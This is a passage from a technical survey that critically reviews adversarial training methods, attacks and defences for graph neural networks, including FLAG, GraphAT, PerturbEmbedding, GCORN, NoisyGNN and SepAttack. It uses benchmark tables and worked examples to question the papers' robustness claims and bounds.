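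For a single feature value with α = 0.01, the random start might be 0.004. If the gradient is positive both times, the model trains on changes of 0.004, 0.014 and 0.024. The last move, to 0.034, has no effect because FLAG updates the weights without another pass. With three passes, FLAG thus trains on one random perturbation and two adversarial ones, the stronger of which has had only two gradient steps. Kong and colleagues want this variety, and on another graph they found a much wider range of perturbation sizes with FLAG than with PGD.

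FLAG does not project the perturbation back into a budget. Kong and colleagues give three reasons: large perturbations can help a model generalise, having one fewer setting makes tuning easier, and there is no accepted threshold below which a change to node features goes unnoticed. The number of steps still limits the change to Mα per value, or 0.03 in the example. But they tune α for performance on clean data, so this limit need not match any attacker's budget.

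The method also uses separate step sizes for perturbing labelled and unlabelled nodes. A neighbour's features should affect a prediction less than the node's own features do, so they can be perturbed more. For simplicity, the method treats all neighbours of labelled nodes as unlabelled. Larger steps for unlabelled nodes helped more on ogbn-products, a shopping graph with labels for 8% of its nodes, than on ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with labels for 54%. Separate step sizes would have no effect on PPI, because every training protein has labels.

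### Gains and losses on ogbn-proteins

The next table gives test ROC-AUC in per cent, with standard deviations over repeated runs. DeeperGCN is a GNN with many more layers than an ordinary GCN.

| Model | Node features | Without FLAG | With FLAG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Average of edge features | 72.51 ± 0.35 | 71.71 ± 0.50 | −0.80 |
| GraphSAGE | Average of edge features | 77.68 ± 0.20 | 76.57 ± 0.75 | −1.11 |
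| DeeperGCN | Sum of edge features | 85.80 ± 0.17 | 85.96 ± 0.27 | +0.16 |

Over ten runs each with and without FLAG, both losses are more than four standard errors from zero. The gain for DeeperGCN is less than two standard errors from zero, so it may be due to chance. Other teams submitted the scores without FLAG to the benchmark's public leaderboard, so small differences in training could also account for a gain of this size.

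Kong and colleagues think the way node features are constructed is important, because both models that lost accuracy used averages. But the model that used sums is also a different model, so the table doesn't show whether the features made the difference. Scale may play a part, since the sum over 200 edges is 200 times the average, which makes the same α a far smaller relative change. Kong and colleagues also report that even large perturbations did not change DeeperGCN's result when it used averages instead of sums, but they give no figures, and the remark appears to be about training with FLAG rather than an attack on the finished model.

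Kong and colleagues also offer a broader explanation, that adversarial perturbations help when features are discrete and harm when they are continuous. To test this, they trained a GCN on Cora with single-step FGSM perturbations. Clean accuracy improved with the original word features but fell after they added enough Gaussian noise to make the features continuous. The losses on ogbn-proteins fit this pattern because its averaged edge features are continuous. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory for the explanation.

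FLAG did better on ogbn-products, where it raised a graph attention network's accuracy from 79.45% to 81.76%. PGD training with eight steps reached only 80.96%, although eight steps should find more harmful perturbations than FLAG's three passes. The most harmful perturbations are evidently not the ones that improve clean accuracy most.

Kong and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack for any of these models, and higher clean accuracy does not show that a model is more robust. Clean accuracy counts the nodes on the correct side of the decision boundary, while robustness depends on how far they are from it. Suppose an ordinary model classifies 80 of 100 nodes correctly, but 15 of those have margins small enough for an attacker to overcome. A model trained on perturbed features classifies 84 correctly, but 30 of those have such small margins. The second model is more accurate on clean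 data, but under attack it classifies only 54 nodes correctly, compared with 65 for the first.

### Disagreement with the neighbours

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, proposed a method called GraphAT, whose perturbations target the agreement between linked nodes. For node i, it looks for the change r to the node's features that solves

max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of Σ_j D( f(xᵢ + r), f(xⱼ) )

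where j runs over the neighbours of i, and D measures how much two predicted distributions differ. GraphAT takes one gradient step of length ε, so the search is FGM with a different loss. Training then adds the remaining disagreement to the ordinary loss as a penalty. Because the penalty compares predictions with each other, it needs no labels and covers every node in the graph.

An extended version, GraphVAT, also penalises changes in a node's own prediction. For unlabelled nodes, the gradient of this objective is zero at the clean features, the same problem described earlier for attacks that measure distance from the clean output. Feng and colleagues avoid this by computing the gradient at a small random displacement from those features.

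On clean data, GraphAT raised a GCN's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.4% on Citeseer, from 81.4% to 82.5% on Cora and from 61.2% to 62.3% on NELL, a knowledge graph. GraphVAT reached 73.7%, 82.6% and 64.7%. The 4.51% improvement in the paper's summary is GraphVAT's relative gain, and its average gain is 3.0 percentage points.

Unlike Kong and colleagues, they also measured accuracy under a feature attack. With ε = 0.01, the GCN's accuracy fell by a relative 21.1% on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, while GraphAT's fell by 4.1% and 1.6%. On Citeseer, this left accuracy at about 54.7% for the GCN and 70.4% for GraphAT.

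The test uses the same attack that GraphAT trains against, with a single step and no restarts, so the result does not show that the gain holds under any other attack. The perturbation budget is also small. If each paper's word features add up to 1, each word in a Citeseer paper with 33 words has a value of about 0.03, so a limit of 0.01 allows a change of about a third of one word's value per paper.

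Maximizing the attack's objective may also fail to cause errors. Making a node's prediction disagree with its neighbours' predictions causes a misclassification only if the neighbours' predictions are correct for that node. They often are in citation graphs, where papers tend to cite others on the same subject. But two interacting proteins might share 30 functions and differ in ten others, so penalizing disagreement would discourage correct predictions for those ten. Feng and colleagues did not test protein graphs, and they left training on several graphs at once, as PPI requires, to future work.

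### Noise in the hidden layers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks*, perturb the network's hidden vectors instead of the node features. Their method, PerturbEmbedding, adds a perturbation ΔH of limited size to these vectors during training. ΔH is either random or generated by a second network that learns to raise the loss. They describe the method as acting on every hidden layer, but apply it only to the first layer's output in the GCN and the graph attention network.

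They argue that this includes feature perturbations as a special case. In the notation used here,

Â(X + ΔX)W = ÂXW + ÂΔXW

so every feature change has the same effect as some hidden change, ΔH = ÂΔXW. The equation is correct, but the size limits do not carry over. Suppose someone multiplies the first layer's weights in a two-layer GCN by ten and divides the second layer's by ten. With ReLUs and no bias terms, the predictions stay exactly the same, and so does their response to any feature change. But the hidden vectors are now ten times as long, so hidden noise of a fixed size matters only a tenth as much. A network could therefore learn to withstand the noise by enlarging its hidden vectors and gain no resistance to altered features.

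The experiments cover seven graphs, none of them protein graphs, and three types of GNN, for 21 combinations. Random noise gave PerturbEmbedding's best clean accuracy in 11 of them and adversarial noise in 10. Most of the benefit therefore did not require searching for harmful changes, although the search mattered in some cases. On Squirrel, a graph in which linked nodes often have different labels, the GCN reached 56.5% with adversarial noise, 51.1% with random noise and 50.7% with none. Random noise usually improves clean accuracy as much as adversarial noise does, but it represents the worst case poorly, which is another reason to separate clean gains from robustness.

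Yang and colleagues also compare PerturbEmbedding with FLAG and other methods on a GCN. FLAG ran out of memory on one graph. On the other six, it raised average accuracy on four and lowered it on two, and every difference was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. PerturbEmbedding did better than FLAG on all six, but its reported score for each graph is the higher of the scores from its random and adversarial versions. FLAG had only one version, so the comparison favours PerturbEmbedding.

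Their robustness tests change only edges. They randomly add up to 30% more edges to Citeseer and Chameleon. They also run two attacks on the graph structure with a budget of 5%, including Xu and colleagues' PGD attack on edges.

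## Orthonormal weights as a defence against feature noise and gradient attacks

PerturbEmbedding adds noise to the hidden vectors, but a network can counteract this noise by rescaling its weights. *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Graph Convolutional Orthonormal Robust Network (GCORN), a GCN that instead keeps its weight matrices close to orthonormal. The columns of an orthonormal matrix have length one and are at right angles to each other. Multiplying by such a matrix never lengthens a vector, so the weights cannot amplify a small change in the features. GCORN trains only on clean data, so it is not tuned to any particular attack.

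### Expected adversarial robustness

Take a graph with features X, draw X′ at random from all the feature matrices within a distance ε of X, and compare the model's two outputs. Abbahaddou and colleagues define the model's vulnerability as

Adv(f) = P[ distance( f(A, X′), f(A, X) ) > σ ]

where σ is the size of output change above which an attack counts as successful. A model has expected adversarial robustness at level γ if Adv(f) ≤ γ. To estimate this probability, they measure the distance between X and X′ by the largest change to any one node's features, so each node has its own limit.

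PGD searches for the worst X′, while this definition averages over all of them, so a model with many input features can be robust by this definition and still be vulnerable to PGD. Suppose the model's margin on a Cora paper depends linearly on that paper's 1,433 features, and the worst perturbation of length ε lowers it by 1. A random perturbation of the same length changes the margin with a standard deviation of only 1/√1433, or about 0.026. If the margin is 0.2, a random perturbation flips the label less than once in a trillion draws, while a single gradient step of length ε always flips it.

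Abbahaddou and colleagues nevertheless state a lemma that expected robustness implies worst-case robustness. They argue that worst-case perturbations are a subset of the neighbourhood, so a random draw is at most as likely to land on a harmful worst-case perturbation as on any harmful perturbation. This is true, but it only limits how often a random draw finds a worst case, and attackers do not choose perturbations at random.

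The paper estimates vulnerability from 100 random perturbations per graph. On Cora, the variance of the estimate hardly changed beyond 40 samples, so 100 are probably enough to estimate an average, but they are far too few to cover the neighbourhood. By the paper's formula, a 95% chance of hitting a smaller ball inside the neighbourhood, with half its radius, would require more than 10⁴³¹ samples for Cora's 1,433 features.

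GCORN had the lowest estimated vulnerability on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. On three graph-classification benchmarks, its estimates were nearly identical to those of two baselines, but it kept 6.8 to 8.7 points more accuracy than a GCN under a gradient attack. If the GCN was one of those baselines, the average estimated vulnerability did not reflect a difference in robustness that appeared under attack.

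### The bound for feature attacks

For a GCN with L layers, Abbahaddou and colleagues prove robustness at the level

γ = (ε/σ) · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖ · ŵ

Each ‖W‖ is the norm of one layer's weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ŵ depends only on the graph and is the largest row sum of Â^L. Each node's row sum is the total weight of all L-step walks that start at that node, where the weight of a walk is the product of the entries of Â along its edges. The paper gives the length of the walks as L − 1, but information takes L steps to pass through L layers. Another version of the bound adds the row sums for all nodes and so limits the total change over the graph.

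In the chain of Ana, Ben and Cleo, Ana's row of Â² sums to 0.92 and Ben's to 1.12, so ŵ is 1.12. If ε is 0.1 and both weight norms are 1, no account's scores can change by more than about 0.11. If both norms are 3, the limit is nine times as high, about 1.01.

Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that feature attacks have more effect in dense graphs because these contain more walks. The normalisation largely removes this dependence on density. If all nodes have the same number of links, every row of Â sums to 1, whether that number is 3 or 300. An uneven distribution of links raises ŵ. For example, in a two-layer network, ŵ is 4.1 for an account with 100 friends who have no other friends.

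The proof first shows that no perturbation within the budget can change the output by more than C = ε‖W₁‖⋯‖W_L‖ŵ. It then applies Markov's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds σ is at most its mean divided by σ. This gives γ = C/σ, which adds no information to the first bound. If C is below σ, no perturbation within the budget can change the output by more than σ, so the true vulnerability is zero. If C is σ or more, γ is at least 1, which every probability satisfies anyway. Abbahaddou and colleagues call γ tight on the basis of estimates for Cora, but that is hard to reconcile with these two cases.

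C is the more useful result because it holds for every perturbation, including the worst one PGD could find. But a small C protects a prediction only if the prediction's margin doesn't also shrink, and Mafi and colleagues argue that shrinking the weights does not help.

### Keeping the weights orthonormal

During training, GCORN replaces each weight matrix with a nearly orthonormal one in every forward pass. It uses an iteration that Björck and Bowie published in 1971, whose simplest version repeats

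W ← W ( I + ½(I − WᵀW) )

The iteration moves all the singular values of W, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions, towards 1. It leaves W unchanged if W is already orthonormal (WᵀW = I). Each round replaces a singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in four rounds. The iteration can fail if W is too large, so GCORN first rescales W using its largest singular value. Unlike ordinary weight shrinkage, which weakens all directions, this method also strengthens the weak ones. Every step is differentiable, so training can adjust the underlying weights as usual.

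Orthonormal weights have a Euclidean norm of 1, but the bound above uses the largest sum of absolute values in any row. For an orthonormal matrix with 16 columns, that sum can be as high as 4, so two layers could contribute a factor of 16. Using the Frobenius norm instead avoids this problem. Multiplying by Â or by orthonormal weights never increases the Frobenius norm of a change, and neither does a ReLU, so the change in the last GCN layer's output is no larger than ΔX in that norm. The tested models then pass this output through another small neural network, which can amplify the change if its weights are not orthonormal, and the paper does not say whether they are.

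The extra computation depends on the size of the weight matrices, not on the number of nodes. Training took 4.8 seconds on Cora, compared with 2.8 for a GCN, and 78.4 seconds on ogbn-arxiv, compared with 77.8. A more precise version of the iteration took 10.9 seconds on Cora and raised accuracy under the weaker noise described below from 77.1% to 78.6%.

### Tests under noise and a gradient attack

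Abbahaddou and colleagues tested GCORN on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed, CS (a graph of computer scientists linked by joint papers) and a version of ogbn-arxiv with 31,971 papers. They normalised the features and treated them as continuous. One attack adds Gaussian noise to every feature, scaled by a strength ψ of 0.5 or 1.0. The other is a gradient attack with a "perturbation rate" of 15%.

They compared GCORN with four defences. GCN-k adds a measure of feature similarity to the message passing, AirGNN adapts how much each node relies on its neighbours, and RGCN represents hidden vectors as Gaussian distributions. Parseval regularisation, which comes from image classification, also pushes weights towards orthonormality. The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

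| Attack | Graph | GCN | GCN-k | AirGNN | RGCN | Parseval | GCORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, ψ = 0.5 | Cora | 68.4 | 69.2 | 73.5 | 71.6 | 72.9 | 77.1 |
| Noise, ψ = 0.5 | Citeseer | 57.8 | 62.3 | 64.6 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 67.8 |
| Noise, ψ = 0.5 | PubMed | 68.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 71.8 | 73.1 |
| Noise, ψ = 0.5 | CS | 85.3 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 88.2 | 87.6 | 89.8 |
| Noise, ψ = 0.5 | ogbn-arxiv | 68.2 | 52.8 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
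| Noise, ψ = 1.0 | Cora | 41.7 | 46.3 | 53.7 | 52.8 | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Noise, ψ = 1.0 | Citeseer | 38.2 | 45.3 | 49.8 | 43.7 | 51.2 | 57.3 |
| Noise, ψ = 1.0 | PubMed | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 65.8 |
| Noise, ψ = 1.0 | CS | 69.9 | 73.2 | 76.7 | 76.2 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Noise, ψ = 1.0 | ogbn-arxiv | 66.4 | 46.6 | 62.7 | 63.0 | 66.1 | 67.3 |
| Gradient, 15% | Cora | 54.1 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
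| Gradient, 15% | Citeseer | 52.3 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 61.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| Gradient, 15% | PubMed | 66.1 | 67.3 | 70.8 | 69.5 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Gradient, 15% | CS | 71.3 | 74.1 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 77.3 | 79.6 |
| Gradient, 15% | ogbn-arxiv | 67.5 | 49.9 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

GCORN has the highest accuracy in every row, although on ogbn-arxiv its lead over the ordinary GCN is less than one point and smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Much of the benefit seems to come from orthonormality itself, not from how GCORN achieves it, since Parseval regularisation gained 14.5 points over the GCN under the gradient attack on Cora, compared with 17.0 for GCORN.

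On Cora, the GCN scored 79.2% on clean data and GCORN 78.8%, so higher clean accuracy does not explain GCORN's gains. The paper reports no clean accuracy for the other four graphs, so GCORN's results there could reflect greater robustness, higher clean accuracy, or both.

The size of the noise is hard to interpret. If ψ multiplies the standard deviation, noise of strength 0.5 has a length of about 19 per Cora paper, more than four times the length of the features of a paper with 19 words (4.4 before normalisation). In a separate test, Abbahaddou and colleagues combined an edge attack with noise of strength 5.0, and the GCN scored 76.7% on Cora, more than it did under noise of strength 0.5 alone. The two tests very probably used different scales for ψ.

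### What the gradient attack leaves open

The paper calls its gradient attack "Proximal Gradient Descent". With a hard limit on the perturbation, this is equivalent to projected gradient descent (PGD), because the proximal step is the same as PGD's projection. Abbahaddou and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the attack, which originally changes edges, and ran their attacks with the DeepRobust library. They don't explain what a rate of 15% means for continuous features. It could limit the share of values that may change or the size of the change. They also don't state a norm, number of steps or step size, or mention random starts or restarts.

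For the ordinary GCN, the gradient attack did less damage than noise of strength 1.0 on all five graphs. On Cora, the noise lowered accuracy to 41.7%, while the gradient attack lowered it only to 54.1%. A well-optimized gradient attack with the same budget should do at least as much damage as random noise, so this one either had a much smaller budget or was poorly optimized. The table therefore doesn't show whether GCORN resists noise or gradient attacks better.

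It is also unclear whether the PGD attack was computed on GCORN itself. Once training ends, GCORN's weights are fixed matrices like those of any GCN, so PGD can attack it without adaptation. Abbahaddou and colleagues describe the attack as white-box, which suggests that they computed gradients on each model separately, but they don't say so. If they instead reused perturbations computed on an ordinary GCN, the test was much weaker. The results are good evidence that GCORN tolerates random noise better than a GCN does, but much weaker evidence that the gain would survive PGD run directly on GCORN with several random starts.

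Under randomised smoothing, GCORN had higher certified accuracy than the GCN on Cora for every tested number of added or deleted features. This result doesn't depend on a gradient search, but smoothing favours models that stay accurate under random flips, as GCORN does. Under Nettack, GCORN classified 77.5% of the targets correctly on Citeseer, compared with 55.8% for the GCN, but RGCN did slightly better than GCORN on PubMed, as did AirGNN on ogbn-arxiv. With 40 targets per run, differences of a point or so mean little.

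### The variant for graph isomorphism networks

Abbahaddou and colleagues also applied orthonormal weights to the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and called the result GIORN. The next table gives accuracy under attack for GIN, then GIORN.

| Graph | Noise, ψ = 0.5 | Noise, ψ = 1.0 | Gradient, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 67.8 → 71.8 | 54.5 → 66.7 | 61.4 → 69.5 |
| Citeseer | 50.1 → 60.8 | 45.1 → 54.4 | 44.1 → 58.3 |
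| PubMed | 72.8 → 74.3 | 67.3 → 68.9 | 70.6 → 73.1 |

The gains are large on Cora and Citeseer and small on PubMed. They also appear in a second architecture, so the benefit is probably not specific to the GCN, but the attack has the same gaps as before.

The theory for GIN is weaker. Its bound replaces εŵ with B·L·Δ + ε, where B limits the size of the features and Δ is the largest number of links any node has. If the attacker changes nothing, ε is zero and the output stays the same, but the bound still allows a change proportional to B·L·Δ, so it is not very informative for small perturbations. The bounds also can't be used to predict which architecture is more robust, since the undefended GIN kept higher accuracy than the undefended GCN in six of the nine comparisons.

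### Noise in the hidden layers

The five researchers who developed GCORN also proposed a defence that relies on randomness. In 2024, Ennadir, Abbahaddou and colleagues, in *A Simple and Yet Fairly Effective Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced NoisyGNN, which adds Gaussian noise to selected hidden layers during training and again at test time. The model's output is then random, so they measure an attack's effect by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs for clean and perturbed features. For two Gaussian distributions with the same variance β in every direction and means a distance d apart, this divergence is d²/(2β). Their bound for a two-layer GCN has the same form:

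γ = (‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ε)² / (2β)

Doubling β halves the bound, but stronger noise also hides more of the information the model needs. Ennadir and colleagues repeat the flawed claim that average robustness guarantees worst-case robustness.

Most of the experiments change edges. The only feature attacks were on ogbn-arxiv, where NoisyGCN, the GCN version of the defence, scored 66.9% on clean data, 65.8% and 64.3% under the two noise levels, and 64.9% under the gradient attack. It outperformed GCN-k, AirGNN and RGCN each time. Under the gradient attack, however, NoisyGCN lost 2.0 points and RGCN lost 1.5, so NoisyGCN's lead over RGCN there came from its higher clean accuracy.

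The comparison also omits the ordinary, undefended GCN. In the GCORN paper, that model's accuracy was 68.2%, 66.4% and 67.5% under attacks with the same names and strengths, higher than NoisyGCN's each time. Both papers list the same accuracies under attack for GCN-k and RGCN, so the settings were probably the same. If so, adding noise made the GCN less accurate under these attacks. But AirGNN's accuracy under the stronger noise is 51.9% in one paper and 62.7% in the other, which casts some doubt on whether the settings matched.

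The same research group has also tried to make models more robust after training. *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustCRF, which samples inputs close to the one under test and adjusts the predictions so that similar inputs receive similar outputs. The method needs no retraining, but it relies on the same idea of average behaviour in a neighbourhood.

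Independent tests are scarce. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues attack defended models mostly through a fixed surrogate. They optimise one attack directly against the defended models but omit attacks designed to circumvent a defence's core mechanism, so their results cannot show how NoisyGNN would fare against PGD that averages its gradients over the injected noise. A search for independent tests of GCORN from 2025 and 2026 found none, although some may exist. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, the 2025 doctoral thesis of GCORN's first author, presents the method again with the same set-up and attacks.

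## A feature attack in closed form compared with restarted gradient descent

When PGD does little damage, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, as with the gradient attack on GCORN. An attack without a search would help distinguish these cases. Mafi and colleagues derive one, SepAttack, from a formula for the feature change that moves a GCN's scores furthest once the ReLUs are removed. It uses no gradients, random starts or restarts, but it is still a white-box attack because it uses the model's weights.

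### Deriving the formula

SepAttack looks for the largest possible change Â^L ΔX W in a linear GCN's scores, where W is again the product of the layers' weight matrices. It solves

max ‖Â^L ΔX W‖ subject to ‖ΔX‖_F ≤ δ

and the solution is

ΔX* = δ v wᵀ

Here v has one entry per node, w has one entry per feature, and both are unit vectors. The entry of v for node i is √(dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ), where dᵢ is the node's number of links, including the self-link. The vector w is the leading singular direction of W, the direction in feature space that the weights stretch most. Every node's features therefore move in the same direction, and a node with four times as many links moves twice as far. Mafi and colleagues call this a separation principle, because v depends only on the graph and w only on the weights.

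The proof needs an upper limit on the total change in the scores and a perturbation that reaches it. Let σ be the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. If Â does not lengthen any vector, the total change is at most δσ.

To see that 1 is the limit for Â, multiply it by the vector whose entries are √dᵢ. Row i gives a sum over the node and its neighbours,

Σⱼ √dⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ) = dᵢ / √dᵢ = √dᵢ

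so Â leaves this vector unchanged, which makes it an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. All its entries are positive, and for a symmetric matrix without negative entries, such an eigenvector always belongs to the largest eigenvalue. The perturbation ΔX* reaches the limit because Â^L v = v and wᵀW has length σ. Mafi and colleagues take a longer route. They write ΔX as a combination of the eigenvectors of Â and show that dividing the budget among several of them cannot beat spending it all on the leading one.

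### The largest change in a small example

In the chain of Ana, Ben and Cleo, the link counts are 2, 3 and 2, so v is about (0.53, 0.65, 0.53). Suppose each account has two features. One unit of the first raises both the "genuine" and the "spam" score by 2, while one unit of the second raises "genuine" by 1 and lowers "spam" by 1:

W = [ 2 2 ; 1 −1 ]

The weights stretch the first feature's direction by √8, or 2.83, and the second's by √2, or 1.41, so the attack changes only the first feature. With δ = 0.3, it adds 0.16 for Ana, 0.20 for Ben and 0.16 for Cleo. The scores change by 0.3 × 2.83 = 0.85 in total, the most any perturbation within the budget can achieve.

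Yet no label changes. Ana's two scores both rise by 0.32, so her margin doesn't change. If the attacker instead lowers the second feature by the same amounts, the scores change by only 0.42 in total, but Ana's margin falls by 0.32 and Ben's by 0.39. The formula maximises the change in the output, not the number of errors.

PGD with cross-entropy avoids this waste because raising all class scores equally doesn't change the loss. For the same reason, training with cross-entropy doesn't push a GCN to learn such a shift, so real weights are probably less extreme than these. But even when w does affect the margins, another direction may cause more errors.

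The ReLUs add a second gap. In networks with more than one layer, the output change in the linear model is not an upper bound on the change in the real one, although Mafi and colleagues state that it is because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and outputs their sum. The combined weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the linear model's output does not depend on x, but the real output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The value δσ is therefore not a certificate for a real GCN. A valid bound has to multiply the norms of the separate layers, as Abbahaddou and colleagues do for GCORN.

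ReLUs respond differently to positive and negative changes, so SepAttack tries both ΔX* and −ΔX* on the real network and keeps the more damaging one. This takes two forward passes, compared with 200 forward and backward passes for PGD with 40 steps and five restarts.

### Texas, Wisconsin and Cornell

Mafi and colleagues compared the two attacks on three graphs from the WebKB collection, in which university web pages are linked by hyperlinks. The task is to classify each page as a student, project, course, staff or faculty page. Fewer than 30% of the links join pages of the same class, so a GCN, which averages over neighbours, does poorly even without an attack.

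The table gives error rates in per cent for a two-layer GCN at δ = 10, as means and standard deviations over five random seeds. The page counts come from *Resolving Oversmoothing with Opinion Dissensus* (2025), and the test pages are about a fifth of each total. The last column compares SepAttack with whichever of PGD and single-step FGM produced the higher error rate.

| Graph | Pages | Test pages | Error, no attack | Error under PGD | Lead of SepAttack, in points |
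|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 183 | 37 | 38.4 | 82.7 ± 22.3 | 6.5 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 51 | 47.1 | 65.9 ± 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Cornell | 183 | 37 | 59.5 | 65.4 ± 3.5 | 11.9 |

On Wisconsin, SepAttack reached an error rate of 73.7 ± 2.6. Its standard deviations on the three graphs ranged from 2.6 to 6.5 points.

These leads amount to only two to three pages on Texas and about four on each of the others. On Texas, PGD's mean has a standard error of 10 points, so a lead of 6.5 could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better on Cornell, where SepAttack did more damage than both gradient attacks on all five seeds. But every seed used the same split into training and test pages, so this result covers only one set of 37 pages. *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily* (2023) warns that graphs this small can give unstable and statistically insignificant results, and points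 out that one class in Texas contains a single page.

PGD did far more damage on some seeds than on others, even though it kept the best of five restarts. SepAttack varied less, which Mafi and colleagues attribute to its having no step sizes or random starts. A gradient attack on features also varied widely in one test by Ngo and colleagues, causing a mean error rate of 45.1% with a standard deviation of 32.3 points.

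PGD may have performed poorly on the web graphs because of its loss function. If it maximised cross-entropy, as is usual, it focused most on pages that the GCN already misclassified, which made up 38% to 60% of the test pages.

SepAttack and PGD have the same budget, so any perturbation that SepAttack produces is also allowed for PGD. Where SepAttack does more damage, PGD has therefore missed a better solution. An evaluator can fix this with little extra computation by adding ΔX* and −ΔX* to PGD's random starting points and keeping the most damaging result overall.

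The budget of 10 also allows less change per node on larger graphs, because it limits the change to the whole feature matrix. Divided equally, it allows each Texas page a change of length 0.74, each Cora paper 0.19 and each PubMed paper 0.07.

### An eigenvalue that should be 1

Mafi and colleagues report that the spectral radius of Â, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is about 2.23 on Wisconsin and 2.30 on Texas and Cornell, compared with about 1 on the citation graphs. They take the higher values as a sign that the formula captures less of what an attacker can do on the web graphs.

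Their proof contradicts these figures. The spectral radius of a symmetric normalised matrix with self-links is exactly 1 on every graph. It cannot depend on whether linked pages share a class, because Â does not contain the labels.

The direction of hyperlinks may explain this. If Mafi and colleagues kept the directions, Â is not symmetric and can make a vector longer. Suppose that nine pages link to a homepage and nowhere else, that the homepage links to nothing, and that only outgoing links and self-links count toward a page's degree. A change of length 1 to the homepage's features reaches each of the nine pages with a weight of 1/√(2 × 1), or 0.71. The combined change after one layer has length √(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 2.3.

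The published figures may be stretching factors of this kind rather than eigenvalues. In that case, the square root of the degree is no longer the best way to divide the budget, and the theorem does not cover these graphs. If Â was symmetric, the figures are wrong. Either way, they cannot explain how SepAttack performed against PGD.

### More damage from PGD on citation graphs

PGD lowered accuracy more than SepAttack on all four citation graphs, although Mafi and colleagues expect the formula to work best on such graphs. They list these drops only to calculate how well perturbations transfer between models, and do not discuss the ranking of the two attacks. The next table gives the drops in percentage points, again at δ = 10 and averaged over five seeds.

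| Graph | Features | Accuracy, no attack | Drop under FGM | Drop under SepAttack | Drop under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Binary | 82.6% | 16.0 | 17.2 | 23.0 |
| Citeseer | Binary | 74.6% | 18.1 | 12.5 | 24.1 |
| Cora-ML | Continuous | 85.5% | 50.0 | 57.4 | 76.2 |
| PubMed | Continuous | 86.1% | 47.8 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

PGD causes drops 1.3 to 1.9 times as large as SepAttack's. On Citeseer and PubMed, even FGM, which takes a single gradient step, causes larger drops than SepAttack. On Cora and Citeseer, all three attacks add fractions of words, so the drops there don't measure what an attacker could do with whole words.

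SepAttack perturbs every node in the same direction, which probably explains much of the gap. In the linear model, this shifts every node's scores towards one class, or towards another if the sign is reversed. Papers that belong to the favoured class become harder to misclassify. A strong enough attack gives every paper the same label, so accuracy cannot fall below that class's share of the papers.

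PubMed's three classes contain about 21%, 39% and 40% of its papers. SepAttack reduced accuracy to 42.4%, close to the share of either larger class, while PGD reduced it to 22.0%, close to the share of the smallest. PGD can search for the most harmful direction, but SepAttack can only choose between two, which may explain the gap. At the largest budget on PubMed, a crude attack that changed every feature of every paper by the same amount did slightly more damage than SepAttack, which fits this explanation.

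### How much the degrees matter

Mafi and colleagues conclude that node degree is the fundamental graph quantity behind vulnerability to feature attacks. Their main evidence comes from replacing v or w with a random vector. On Cora-ML, accuracy was 28.1% under the original SepAttack, 74.3% with a random v, and 85.4% with a random w, which is almost the same as without an attack. On Cora, the three figures were 65.4%, 81.1% and 82.6%.

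The random v is a poor comparison because its entries have mixed signs. Neighbouring nodes then move in opposite directions, and the GCN's averaging cancels much of the change. In the three-account chain, raising a feature at Ana and lowering it equally at Cleo leaves a quarter of the change after two layers. An equal change to all three accounts reaches 99.5% of the theoretical maximum, even though it ignores their degrees.

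The same holds, less exactly, on the citation graphs. When Mafi and colleagues kept w but changed every node equally, the attack's damage fell by only 3 to 10 points. Most of the effect of v therefore comes from moving all nodes in the same direction, and less comes from degree.

### Whole words and single targets

A second version of SepAttack targets a single node t and maximises the rival class's lead over the correct class. It divides the budget among the attacker nodes in proportion to their weights for t in Â^L, and perturbs their features along the difference between the two classes' columns of W. Because the objective is the margin between the two scores, the attack uses no budget on shifts that raise both equally. For binary features, it makes the highest-scoring flips that the data allow.

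Mafi and colleagues tested this version on 40 correctly classified papers in each of five runs. When SepAttack could flip five words in the target itself, it succeeded for 23.0% of targets on Cora and 19.5% on Citeseer. Nettack, limited to changing features, succeeded for 19.5% and 10.5%. IG-Attack, which ranks flips by gradients averaged over several intermediate inputs, succeeded for 13.0% and 6.0%. SepAttack had the highest success rate at every budget from one to five flips, whether the attacker altered the target or its neighbours.

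On Cora, SepAttack's lead over Nettack at five flips is 7 of 200 targets. This lead is hard to attribute to the formula, because Nettack scores a word flip in a linear GCN by the same product of a graph weight and a difference between class weights. With the same weights and the same allowed flips, the two methods should choose the same words. But Nettack normally uses a separate surrogate model and rejects words that look out of place, while SepAttack uses the weights of the model under attack. These two differences may explain the whole lead.

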